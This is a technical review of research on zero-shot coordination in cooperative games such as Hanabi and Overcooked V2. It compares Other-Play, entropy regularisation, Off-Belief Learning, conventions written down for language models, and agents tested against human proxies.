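*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the need to know a game's symmetries in advance. The method looks for relabellings of actions and observations that turn good self-play policies into other equally good ones, even if the relabelling changes how the game unfolds. Suppose two players get 1 point immediately if both choose A, or 1 point on the next turn if both choose B. Swapping A and B turns one perfect convention into another, and a stranger is just as likely to have learned either, but the swap isn't a symmetry of the game because the points arrive at different times.

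To find such relabellings in Hanabi, each designer trained six self-play agents and froze them. The designer then swapped two actions at random and trained a network to relabel the agents' observations so that the agents scored as high as possible. After 64 attempts, the designer kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for Other-Play.

With a standard learning algorithm, agents from different designers averaged 4.02 points together. Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries raised this to 8.61, and the 11 learned relabellings raised it to 21.64. The team score fell only from 24.04 to 23.74. The score of 8.61 is far below Hu and colleagues' results with Other-Play, so the benefit of known symmetries depends on the rest of the training method.

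The loss in team score was much larger in one layout of Overcooked V2, where it fell from 162 to 28 while the average score between designers rose from 6.7 to 15.8. These agents were more consistent mainly because they had become poor partners for everyone, including their own copies.

Muglich and colleagues' method doesn't solve the two-lever game either, because no relabelling of levers turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers, repeating and switching are no longer equally good. After a match, repeating is the only clear choice, since switching would leave two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both players can move to the lever that neither has pulled. Other-Play finds this solution, while Off-Belief Learning leaves both players choosing at random.

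### Keeping the partner unpredictable during training

A simpler approach is to train with a larger entropy bonus, which doesn't require finding symmetries. This bonus, often used in reinforcement learning, is α times the policy's entropy and rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. Designers usually keep α small, just large enough to encourage exploration. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that every finite common-payoff game has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. This policy treats interchangeable things alike, even though the agent is never told which things are interchangeable.

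Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. They gain 2 points if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they gain 1 point. Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so agents from different runs average zero when paired. But if the partner chooses all three actions equally often, A and B each earn a third of a point on average, while C earns 1. A large enough bonus keeps the partner unpredictable during training, so the agent learns to prefer C. In this game, the threshold for the bonus is between 1.0 and 1.2.

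A policy trained this way acts too randomly to score well, so after training the designer makes it always choose its most probable action. This removes the randomness but keeps the preferences the policy has learned.

The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate probability for every situation and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy learning in finite steps, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof. The experiments are therefore important evidence that the idea works with neural networks. In Hanabi, they used α = 0.01 as the low setting and 0.05 as the high one, or 0.08 with five players:

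| Players | Low α, own copies | Low α, other runs | High α, own copies | High α, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, changing this one setting raised the score between runs by 9 points and lowered the team score by 0.03. With five players, another network design reduced the remaining gap, scoring 23.73 with copies and 23.59 between runs. Forkel and colleagues also retrained Off-Belief Learning up to level 6 for two players. It scored 24.30 between runs, slightly less than the simpler method. Each run took at least 240 hours on a single processor, while the simpler agents trained in a little over 40 hours on the same type of processor.

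These results suggest that much of the incompatibility in earlier Hanabi research came from a poorly chosen setting, since designers tuned their agents for the team score alone. They also partly meet the stricter version of zero-shot coordination, because agents trained with different values of α worked together almost perfectly if the values were high and fairly close. Designers therefore wouldn't have to agree on an exact number.

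The method fails when good cooperation depends on a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the pet game, Alice can end the game for 1 point. If showing Bob the pet loses 3 points, a high α leads to the best solution without a code, which scores 7. If it loses 8, showing the pet would still score 2, but Alice learns to end the game because her unpredictable partner might guess wrong. The same problem seems to occur on a larger scale in the card game Yokai, where agents scored equally with copies of themselves and with strangers only when α was so high that they hardly learned to play.

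A high α also fails in games like the lever game. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which players score 3 points for matching on either of two options and 2 for matching on a third. With an unpredictable partner, each 3-point option is worth more than the 2-point one, so the agent chooses between the first two at random and averages 1.5. If both players chose the third option, they would always score 2. By the same reasoning, the agent would ignore the 0.9 lever. The bonus stops the agent from preferring one of several equivalent options, but doesn't teach it to look for an option that has no equivalent.

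### Do people avoid arbitrary conventions?

The lever game leaves out information that people normally use. If the levers were in a row, many people would probably choose one at the end or in the middle. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. In a famous example, you have to decide where to go to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. A good answer depends on knowing which places other people would think of, and the rules of the game don't contain that knowledge. Both papers on the lever game discuss focal points and deliberately exclude them.

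People also rely on conventions that nobody could derive. A robot that doesn't assume a side of the road could slow down whenever it meets another, which would be safe but waste time if everyone else keeps left. The problem would be worse in bridge. A random player's bid reveals nothing about its cards, so a level 1 agent would learn nothing from its partner's calls. A level 2 agent might interpret the 2♦ reply that shows hearts as a wish to play with diamonds as trumps.

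These methods have a better chance in Hanabi, because hints have a literal meaning that everyone shares. "Off-Belief Learning", by Hu and colleagues, cites experiments in which people reason only a few steps ahead about others, and fewer when they expect an inexperienced partner. The low levels of the method's hierarchy resemble this limited reasoning. At level 4, the agent was about as likely as a clone of human players to act on colour or rank alone, and it cooperated with that clone better than an Other-Play agent did.

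But experienced Hanabi players have conventions too, which probably helped expert pairs in the piKL3 experiment score more than pairs of level 1 agents. People also change their conventions during a game as they get to know a partner, and they try to make their discards predictable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Off-Belief Learning captures neither habit.

Avoiding arbitrary conventions is therefore a sensible default when people who share only the rules first play together. But in an established group, a newcomer who reasons only from the rules won't understand what the others are doing. An agent that joins such a group has to learn its conventions by observation or have someone explain them.

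## Telling the agent the convention in words

People who play together regularly tend to explain their conventions to a newcomer before the first game. H-Group, the Hanabi community whose games Fukushima and Puphal studied, agrees on a set of conventions before each game. A designer can likewise explain a convention to an agent in ordinary language. This requires no recorded games or pool of partners, and the convention can be arbitrary, but someone must have written it down.

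H-Group has written down its conventions at length. In *The Beginner's Guide*, it asks newcomers to read for about an hour before they play. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes how players progress through conventions arranged in levels from 1 to 25, and says the conventions have to be intuitive and easy to remember. According to H-Group's *learning path*, members keep to the basics when they play with somebody new, so an agent that knows only Level 1 is in much the same position as a human beginner.

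At Level 1, a hint means either "play this card" or "keep this card". Players normally discard their oldest card without a hint, called the chop. If a hint touches the chop, it refers to that card. Otherwise it refers to the newest of the cards that had no hint before. A hint on the chop can be a request to keep the card if it is a 2, a 5 or the last remaining copy of something the team needs. A hint on any other card is a request to play it, after any cards that have to come first. Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, the yellow stack 4 and the purple stack 2. Your partner tells you that one card, not your chop, is a 4. From the hint alone, it could be any colour, but under the convention it must be red, green or blue, so you can safely play it.

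### Earlier ways of adding a convention

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a language model to turn a written instruction into a preference among actions. During reinforcement learning, they used this preference as the anchor in place of the clone of human play that KL regularisation would normally use.

Hu and Sadigh first tried instructing an agent in words in a game with five balls, some of which add a point while the rest subtract one. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Once Bob has picked up a ball, picking it again subtracts a point. Many codes linking Alice's numbers to Bob's choices are equally good, and agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned codes that no person would guess. Hu and Sadigh then instructed Bob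 to select the same number as Alice. In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball that Alice named and to quit when she repeated a number. The instruction didn't mention quitting, so the agents must have learned to do that from the reward.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction to play cards after colour hints and another to play cards after rank hints. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each possible reply to the partner's last action fitted the instruction, and recorded only yes or no. GPT-3.5 received no information about the cards on the table, so its answers could only push training towards one style of play. Agents trained with either instruction averaged about 23.8 points when paired across separate training runs, the same as agents trained without one.

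Ten people then played one game with each of three agents. They averaged 9.80 points with the agent that had no instruction, 7.80 with an instructed agent when they hadn't seen its instruction, and 18.70 with an instructed agent when they had. The standard errors are between 2 and 3.4 points, but the difference between 7.80 and 18.70 is large enough to be convincing. Training on a written convention made the agent a better partner only for people who had read the same text.

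GPT-3.5 could convey only a very simple convention in this way. Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, added conventions derived from H-Group's to the list of actions a learning agent can choose from. This allows more complicated conventions, but a programmer has to code each one by hand, and it is easy to make mistakes. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which steers one of two Hanabi agents towards a named convention, describes the chop as the newest card without a hint. In H-Group's system it is the oldest, so an agent that followed the paper's definition would keep discarding the wrong card.

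Dizdarević and colleagues avoided the programming by giving a language model the Level 1 conventions and having it choose every move, so the model must run on every turn.

### Language models as strangers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that language models did not coordinate even fairly well with strangers without instructions, despite having read a lot about how people behave. They tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on nine small games, including the pet game from the work on Off-Belief Learning. In that game, Alice can signal to Bob with a light, or give up 5 points to show him whether the pet is a cat or a dog. In one attempt, Gemini, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning of the light was more natural than the other, but still turned it on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a warning and guessed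 dog.

The researchers also asked models to write a complete program for both players in a single attempt. The table gives average scores in the pet game, where showing the pet guarantees 5 points.

| Model that wrote the program | Both players from one program | Programs from separate runs of the model | Paired with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
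| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average of five models | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Gemini had a perfect inter-seed score but still did badly with outsiders overall. Its runs shared a private convention without having trained together. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, matching "cat" with the first signal and "dog" with the second, but some put "on" first and others put "off" first. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

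The same habit was useful in another game. The players could either try to match the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 or take a safe 8 points. Nearly all the programs matched them in order, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points when they played together. A method that ignores labels, such as Other-Play, would have taken the safe 8 points.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a general principle, to avoid any code that an equally good one could replace. With this advice, every pairing of the four models tested scored exactly 5 in the pet game. But the advice also made models too cautious. In a ten-round version, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the advice by agreeing on a code as they played. With the advice, they took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

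### Writing a policy as a program

Chirra and colleagues returned to the question in November 2026 with stronger models and gave them the chance to test what they wrote. Each run had three steps:

1. The model received a description of the rules, the scoring and what each player can observe. It had no internet access, no access to the simulator's source code and no advice on strategy.
2. For up to two hours, it wrote a policy as a program, ran games in which the program played with itself, and revised it. It also had to record the reason for each revision.
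3. It submitted the program that it expected to score highest with partners written independently. The program then played without any further help from the model.

The model couldn't measure its score with strangers because it never saw their programs. It had only the self-play score and instructions not to treat that score as the goal. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own stranger programs to practise with. It found that some of them couldn't read its signals, so it changed its program to switch to another signal when its partner seemed confused.

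The team first tested the programs on the six layouts of Overcooked V2, in which only one cook can see the recipe. In the two Demo Cook layouts, the other cook can infer the recipe from the first ingredient in the pot. In the two Grounded layouts, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. The two Test-time layouts have neither clue, so the cooks have to invent signals and learn from each delivery whether they were understood correctly. The table shows average scores for pairs of programs from separate runs. The first column of scores gives the best of six earlier methods, which include self-play, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play.

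| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Some of the earlier methods had barely learned to cook. Fictitious Co-Play, for instance, averaged 22 points with its own copies in Demo Cook Simple, so its low score with strangers is weak evidence about its ability to coordinate. Self-play agents are a fairer comparison because they cooked well with their own copies but never averaged more than 40 points with agents from other training runs.

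The Test-time results are the most surprising, because no fixed convention would be enough. In one of Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter, watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot, and remembers the result. If the partner does nothing, the cook tries another marker. If the marker changes while a soup is under way, the partner can take this as a correction. One of Fable's programs tracks the probabilities of 17 explanations for the other cook's position and direction, including that they mean nothing, and updates them after deliveries.

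In Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. In the nine-card version where players must remember what they have seen, Other-Play scored almost zero, while Fable's programs averaged 6.9 points when paired across runs. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, but over only 25 games. With 16 cards and perfect memory, ordinary self-play agents scored zero even with their own copies, while Astra's and Fable's programs both averaged 8.0 across runs.

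Programs written by different models also worked well together, and Astra and Fable made the best pair. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, programs from any two of the strongest models averaged higher than the best inter-seed score of any earlier method.

These results show that the earlier finding does not hold when a strong model can test and revise its program. Both the newer models and the revision contributed. Astra beat the best earlier method in nine of ten environments even when it wrote its program in a single attempt. Revising the first draft raised the inter-seed score in all 30 combinations of model and environment. Even after revising, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged only 8 points between runs in Test-time Simple.

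The finding still holds for models that choose each move themselves. Hayler and colleagues tried newer models as Alice in the pet game. Claude Opus 5 never showed Bob the pet at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it only 11% of the time at high effort, while the older GPT-5.2 had shown it about 75% of the time.

### Supplying the H-Group conventions

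In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues compared programs written from the rules alone with programs written from the rules and H-Group's Level 1 documentation. They tested both kinds with Will-Hanabi, a conventional bot that plays by Level 1, and with Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies, which were trained on human games.

| Model | Will-Hanabi, rules only | Will-Hanabi, with Level 1 | Human proxies, rules only | Human proxies, with Level 1 |
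|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

Two copies of Will-Hanabi average 21.05 when paired together, so Fable's programs with the documentation were nearly as good partners for the bot as another copy of it.

The same documentation lowered Fable's score with the human proxies by 1.17 points. That is only about one and a half standard errors, and Astra's and Sol's scores rose slightly, so the loss may be due to chance. But the documentation clearly helped far less with the proxies than with Will-Hanabi, which suggests that a written convention, like a cloned one, suits the group it came from. The people in the recorded games probably didn't all keep to Level 1, and a program that interprets every hint by the Level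 1 rules will misread players who don't.

A weak model can also do worse with instructions than without them. Luna's programs averaged 13.82 points when playing with copies of themselves if Luna had only the rules, but 1.54 if Luna also had to implement Level 1.

With three or more players, H-Group members can use a "finesse", which the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* explains as a promise that other players have to fulfil. Suppose the red stack is at 1, Bob holds the red 2 without knowing it, and Cathy holds the red 3. Alice gives Cathy a hint about her red 3, which can't be played yet. Bob, who moves next, realises that the hint makes sense only if he has the red 2, so he plays his first card, although nobody has given him a hint about it. Cathy then plays the 3, so a single hint has got two cards played.

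Fukushima and Puphal found that people's advantage over Off-Belief Learning agents lies mainly in hints of this kind, which point to a card other than the ones they touch. No level of those agents learned to use them. Astra's programs hardly ever tried a finesse when they had only the rules. With the H-Group documentation, they gave the necessary hint in 43% of cases where a simple finesse was possible, and the team completed it in 32%. Three copies of Will-Hanabi completed 48%.

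### Training a network to follow the program

The programs' weakness in Hanabi is their team score, which is several points below that of trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write rules for everything that a long history of play reveals about the hidden cards. Networks learn this well from billions of moves, but nobody can simply hand them a convention. The team therefore trained a network by self-play with the loss

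L(π) = L_SP(π) + 0.2 × L_code(π),

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss. L_code is the average of −log π(a), with a the action that the written program would choose in the same situation. If the network gives that action a probability of 90%, the second term adds about 0.02 to the loss. At 10%, it adds 0.46. This has the same form as the penalty in HDR-IPPO, with the program in place of a clone.

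A network trained this way with Astra's program averaged 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, more than the bot scores with its own copy.

Self-play did not remove the simple finesse, even though one is possible on only about 0.4% of turns and ignoring such a rare convention lowers the average score very little. In three-player games, the network trained with Astra's program completed 45% of possible simple finesses, compared with 32% for the program itself. Self-play apparently kept the finesse because it earns points, which may not be true of every convention worth keeping.

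### The same models given each aim

Because a model writes its policy on request, the designer can change the policy's aim by changing a few sentences of the request. Chirra and colleagues used this to compare two aims directly on the six Overcooked V2 layouts. With the same model, tools and time limit, they asked for either the highest self-play score or the highest score with independently written partners. For the first aim, they kept the program with the best measured self-play score. For the second, the model had to use its own judgement.

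When the goal was self-play, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves, but the gap between that score and the inter-seed score also grew. When the goal was to play with strangers, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher with strangers. A more capable model gets better at what the designer asks for, so it doesn't become a more compatible partner by default. If the designer asks for a high team score, it finds more specialised conventions. Lockhart and colleagues' two bridge agents diverged in a similar way, although the difference there was in the simulated partner.

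Scores on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed give an idea of how many points agents lose with their own copies when they are built to play with strangers. In *Block Grid*, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 90 points with their own copies and 31 with agents from other runs. Astra's programs, which were written for strangers, averaged 74 and 66, which is 16 points lower with their own copies and 35 higher with strangers. In *Pipeline Cook*, the programs lost nothing with their own copies, scoring 81 with them and 77 with programs from other runs, compared with 80 and 36 for self-play.

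### What the models already share

All the programs in an inter-seed test come from the same language model, and even Astra and Fable presumably learned from much of the same text. The programs may therefore coordinate through a shared convention that nobody gave them, as Gemini's runs did in the pet game. Chirra and colleagues worded the prompt differently in every run, which guards against conventions based on the wording but not against habits the model already had. The good scores between different companies' models are stronger evidence, because Gemini failed that test.

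A shared habit isn't necessarily a fault, since people rely on focal points too. But two language models may share habits that people don't.

Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for the programs' scores. When Chirra and colleagues questioned the models about Overcooked V2, both Claude models they asked could name all six layouts, but no model could draw one exactly. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any layouts or describe what made them difficult, yet its programs outscored every earlier method. The programs also did well on the two new layouts. However, the questions test only what a model can recall on request, so they wouldn't reveal a general habit, such as putting cats before dogs.

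Memory is a more serious concern in Hanabi, because the models already had some knowledge of the H-Group conventions. Four models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about Level 1, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. This prior knowledge may be why Fable scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi from the rules alone, when Off-Belief Learning agents scored about 5. The rise to 20.25 therefore shows what the documentation adds for a model with partial knowledge of the convention. A convention recently invented by a small group would be a harder test, and closer to what many users would need.

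Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with people, and they warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. Will-Hanabi applies Level 1 the same way in every game, whereas people forget rules, misread hints and use conventions from higher levels. A program that treats every hint as deliberate could lose a game because of one such mistake. Hu and Sadigh tested their agents with people, but with only ten, and used a convention that fits in two sentences.

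## What compatibility costs in Hanabi, and whether it needs human data

Designers usually choose their own test partners, which makes scores hard to compare across methods. Hanabi is the main exception. A 2025 study and a November 2026 study each paired several kinds of agent with the same human-like partners. The results help separate how much following a human convention lowers the score from how much playing with a weaker partner does. They also show how well an agent can play without records of human play.

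### The challenge and its human proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), in which entrants submit agents to play Hanabi with human proxies. They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, all played with H-Group conventions. Players combine conventions from different levels, so their styles vary within that system.

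Two clones trained on the two-player games each averaged about 19 points when paired with copies of themselves. One scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%. Self-play with a KL penalty for deviating from the clone's play raised the averages to 22.55 and 22.97 and almost eliminated the zero scores. The resulting agents are the two-player proxies, and the team made two more for three-player games.

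Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that this extra training had not made the proxies play less like people:

- They paired each proxy with the original clones. These pairs generally scored more than the clones did with their own copies, so the proxies had kept conventions that the clones understood.
- They tested the proxies on games kept out of training. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves, compared with 67% for the clones. The person's actual move was among a proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time.
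- They compared playing habits. When a hint was available, people gave one on 47% of turns and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much about the cards they played as people did.
- They annotated one complete game and found that 88% of the moves followed H-Group conventions. Some of the errors looked human, such as a hint that resembled a standard request to save a 2. But one player also failed three times to play a blue 3 that its partner had asked for.

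These checks are good evidence that the proxies play like the recorded players most of the time, but they could fail to show that a rare convention is missing. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with Off-Belief Learning agents but lost the ones specific to people, mainly hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Such hints lead to only about 4% of the cards people play, so losing them would barely change an average.

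The proxies also represent skilled players. The games used to build them average 23.09 points, whereas Fukushima and Puphal's sample from the same website averages 18.52. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test would be to have people play with the proxies, but they leave this to future work.

The team released only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, to encourage methods that need little data. It keeps the remaining games and the proxies private so entrants can't train with the partners they will be tested with. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games per setting. Entrants can also take on a second task, predicting people's moves in unseen games.

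### High team scores, very different partner scores

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested several methods with the two-player proxies and with Will-Hanabi, the hand-written bot that follows H-Group's Level 1. The hybrid in the table is the network they trained by combining self-play with imitation of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the Level 1 documentation.

| Training method | With own copies | With other runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
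|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Hybrid (Astra) | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

For comparison, the proxies average 23.80 with copies of themselves in this study, and Will-Hanabi averages 21.05. The researchers used six hybrid agents and four for each of the other methods, and ran 1,024 games per pairing.

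The team scores differ by at most 0.41 points, while the scores with the proxies differ by up to 10 and those with Will-Hanabi by up to 18. A designer who looked only at team scores would choose ordinary self-play, which does worst with Will-Hanabi and second worst with the proxies.

Training agents to coordinate across runs doesn't make them coordinate with people either. The high entropy bonus raised scores between agents from different runs by almost 9 points, but these agents scored about 2 points less with the human proxies than ordinary self-play agents did. That loss could be chance, because the ordinary agents' average has a standard error of 1.54. An error that large suggests that the conventions from separate self-play runs varied widely in how well they suited the proxies. The high-entropy agents all learned nearly the same convention, and it suited the proxies badly.

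Off-Belief Learning shows the same pattern. A level 6 version, built on a different learning algorithm, scored 24.32 between runs, more than the level 4 agents in the table, but only 14.92 with the proxies.

The level 4 agents did almost four times as well with the proxies as with Will-Hanabi, although both partners come from the H-Group tradition. This may be because the proxies can adapt during a game. Their networks retain information from earlier turns, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to adjust to a partner's different convention after an unexpected move. Will-Hanabi was written to apply particular rules, so it may keep misinterpreting the moves of a partner that doesn't use them. A real player might be closer to either one, so an agent tested only with the more adaptable partner may have an inflated score.

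With copies of itself, the hybrid scores 0.25 points less than ordinary self-play, but with the proxies it scores 8.15 points more, so it is the better choice if more than about 3% of its games will be with partners like the proxies. In bridge, the threshold was about 45%.

### Where the points go

An agent could score lower in a compatible team than in a team of self-play copies for three reasons: the human convention may carry less information than a private one, the partner may make mistakes, or the agent may have to hedge between partners who use different conventions. In Hanabi, the human convention appears to lower scores only a little. Partners' limitations can lower them more, and neither study tested hedging properly.

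**A less informative convention.** The best estimate comes from comparing the hybrid with the high-entropy agents, because both learned with the same algorithm and only the hybrid also imitated the written program. With two players, the hybrid's team score is 0.20 points lower. Chirra and colleagues also trained hybrids for larger teams:

| Players | Self-play, own copies | Hybrid, own copies | Self-play with Will-Hanabi | Hybrid with Will-Hanabi |
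|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 4.41 | 21.97 |
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.38 | 7.18 | 22.91 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.14 | 8.85 | 22.28 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.16 | 11.94 | 20.03 |

The loss in score grows from 0.20 points with two players to 0.54 with five. Some of it may come from the quality of the program's play rather than the convention, because the hybrid learned to imitate all the program's moves, including bad ones, and the program averaged only 21.53 with its own copies in two-player games. But self-play may not find the best private code in larger teams. With five players, the hat-guessing program with search averaged 24.94, 1.78 more than the hybrid. Following a human convention could therefore considerably lower the score of a large team that can use such a code.

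The hybrid could also abandon parts of Level 1 where another choice earned more, so its team score doesn't measure how much strictly following the convention would lower the score. Its results with Will-Hanabi show only that it kept enough of the convention to be understood.

Dizdarević and colleagues' experiments with the KL penalty also suggest that staying close to human play doesn't have to lower the team score. They trained eight agents from one two-player clone, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.70. Team scores were highest, at 23.42, with a weight of 0.13, and lowest at the two extremes. With no penalty, the agent scored perfectly in 143 of 5,000 games, compared with 1,599 at a weight of 0.13. It also predicted only 33% of people's moves, compared with 61%. Here, as in bridge, human play seems to have helped the agent learn. But the best of these agents scored about a point less than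 Chirra and colleagues' self-play agents, so the experiment doesn't show that human conventions are as good as any private conventions.

Fukushima and Puphal provide more direct evidence that people's hints do not lack meaning. People's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the hints' literal content implied, compared with 21.7 points for level 5 Off-Belief Learning agents. People and agents did equally well when they played a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The gap was widest for hints like the finesse. In 193 cases, a person played a card that had never received a hint, right after a colour hint about a different card. The literal information implied a 70% chance of failure, but only 6% of these plays failed.

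This measure is separate from the game score. The level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points, compared with 18.52 in the human games, although the agents' plays relied less on unspoken meaning. People's lower scores may therefore come more from mistakes and poor choices than from a weak convention.

Another of Fukushima and Puphal's experiments suggests why very different conventions can produce similar team scores. They prevented level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which normally accounts for 40% of their plays. Many of the blocked plays then happened a turn later, and they failed no more often. The average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, even though the agents had no chance to retrain. The researchers also blocked eight more narrowly defined types of informative play. The losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking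 all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Apparently, the agents could get much of the same benefit in other ways until too many of those were blocked as well.

The hybrid averages 24.28 with copies of itself and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Much of the 2.31-point difference probably comes from the bot's weaknesses, since the hybrid is already a better partner for the bot than another copy of the bot is. Some of the difference may still come from misunderstandings, because nobody knows the highest score a perfect partner could reach with the bot.

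With the proxies, misunderstanding accounts for more of the loss. The hybrid scores 21.75 with them, 2.53 less than with copies of itself. But the proxies average 23.80 with copies of themselves, so a suitable partner could score at least that much with them despite any mistakes they make. A partner that understood the proxies better could therefore recover at least 2.05 of the 2.53 points.

A self-play agent would also lose points to the same partner's mistakes, so those losses don't really come from training for compatibility. The training hurts performance when the agent adapts to those mistakes and then meets a partner who doesn't make them. In Canaan and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, for instance, agents trained with a single bot did very badly with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues did not publish team scores for their best-response agents, so we can't tell from their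 challenge whether the same thing happened to those agents.

Hedging between partners can lower an agent's score even when nobody makes a mistake. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, the safe action earns half of what an agent could get if it knew its partner's convention. In Hanabi, an agent could hedge by avoiding conventions altogether, as level 1 of Off-Belief Learning does, but that agent scores about 3.4 points less than self-play.

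The hybrid didn't face such a choice, because its two test partners come from the same tradition. Chirra and colleagues' written programs give a rough indication of how much hedging lowers scores. The first set was for partners with unknown habits, and the second was for partners known to follow Level 1. Paired with copies of themselves, Astra's programs averaged 19.69 in the first set and 21.53 in the second, while Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 20.55 and 21.81. Knowing the partner's convention may have removed the need for caution. But the documentation also contains useful tactics, and it lowered the team score of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs from 21.93 to 18.59. A better test would pair one agent with members of two groups whose conventions conflict, without telling it which group each partner belongs to.

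### What the recorded games add

Unlike the November 2026 comparison, the 2025 challenge included agents that learned from human games. In the table below, the "small set" is the released games. The entrants' clones trained on 1,000 of these games for each number of players, and the rest were used to choose the best version. The "full set" is the private collection used to build the proxies.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
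|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | Small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with Level 1 conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
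| Clone | Small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies with each other | Full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

These initial results also appear on the challenge's blog, AH2AC2. The last two rows are reference points rather than entries, because they use data that entrants don't have. The organisers post new results automatically on the challenge's website.

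With two players, Off-Belief Learning scored higher than every method that used the small set, so an agent can coordinate fairly well with the proxies without any recorded games. Human data still helped when there was enough of it, as the best response to a clone of the full set scored 1.55 points more than Off-Belief Learning and came within 0.17 points of the proxies' own average. But the test favoured this agent because it had practised with a clone made from the same games as the proxies, and it might lose some of its advantage with players from another community.

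The quality of the human model mattered a great deal. The clone of the small set predicted 46% of people's moves, compared with 67% for clones of the full set, and the best response scored 3.18 points higher with the full set. Self-play with a KL penalty seems to depend even more on the amount of data, since a penalty for leaving human play is of limited use when the reference describes human play poorly. It scored only 12.76 with the small clone as its reference, while the same method with the full set produced the proxies themselves.

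The prediction task also shows that an agent can be a good partner without resembling a person. Dizdarević and colleagues scored predictions by the average of −log p, where p is the probability an agent gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better. The clone of the small set had the lowest loss of the entries, 0.86, but was the worst partner. The best response to it was the second-best partner but had a loss of 10.82, while giving all 20 actions equal probability would have a loss of about 3. The best response predicted people poorly because it had learned how to respond to a partner who played like a person, not how to imitate one.

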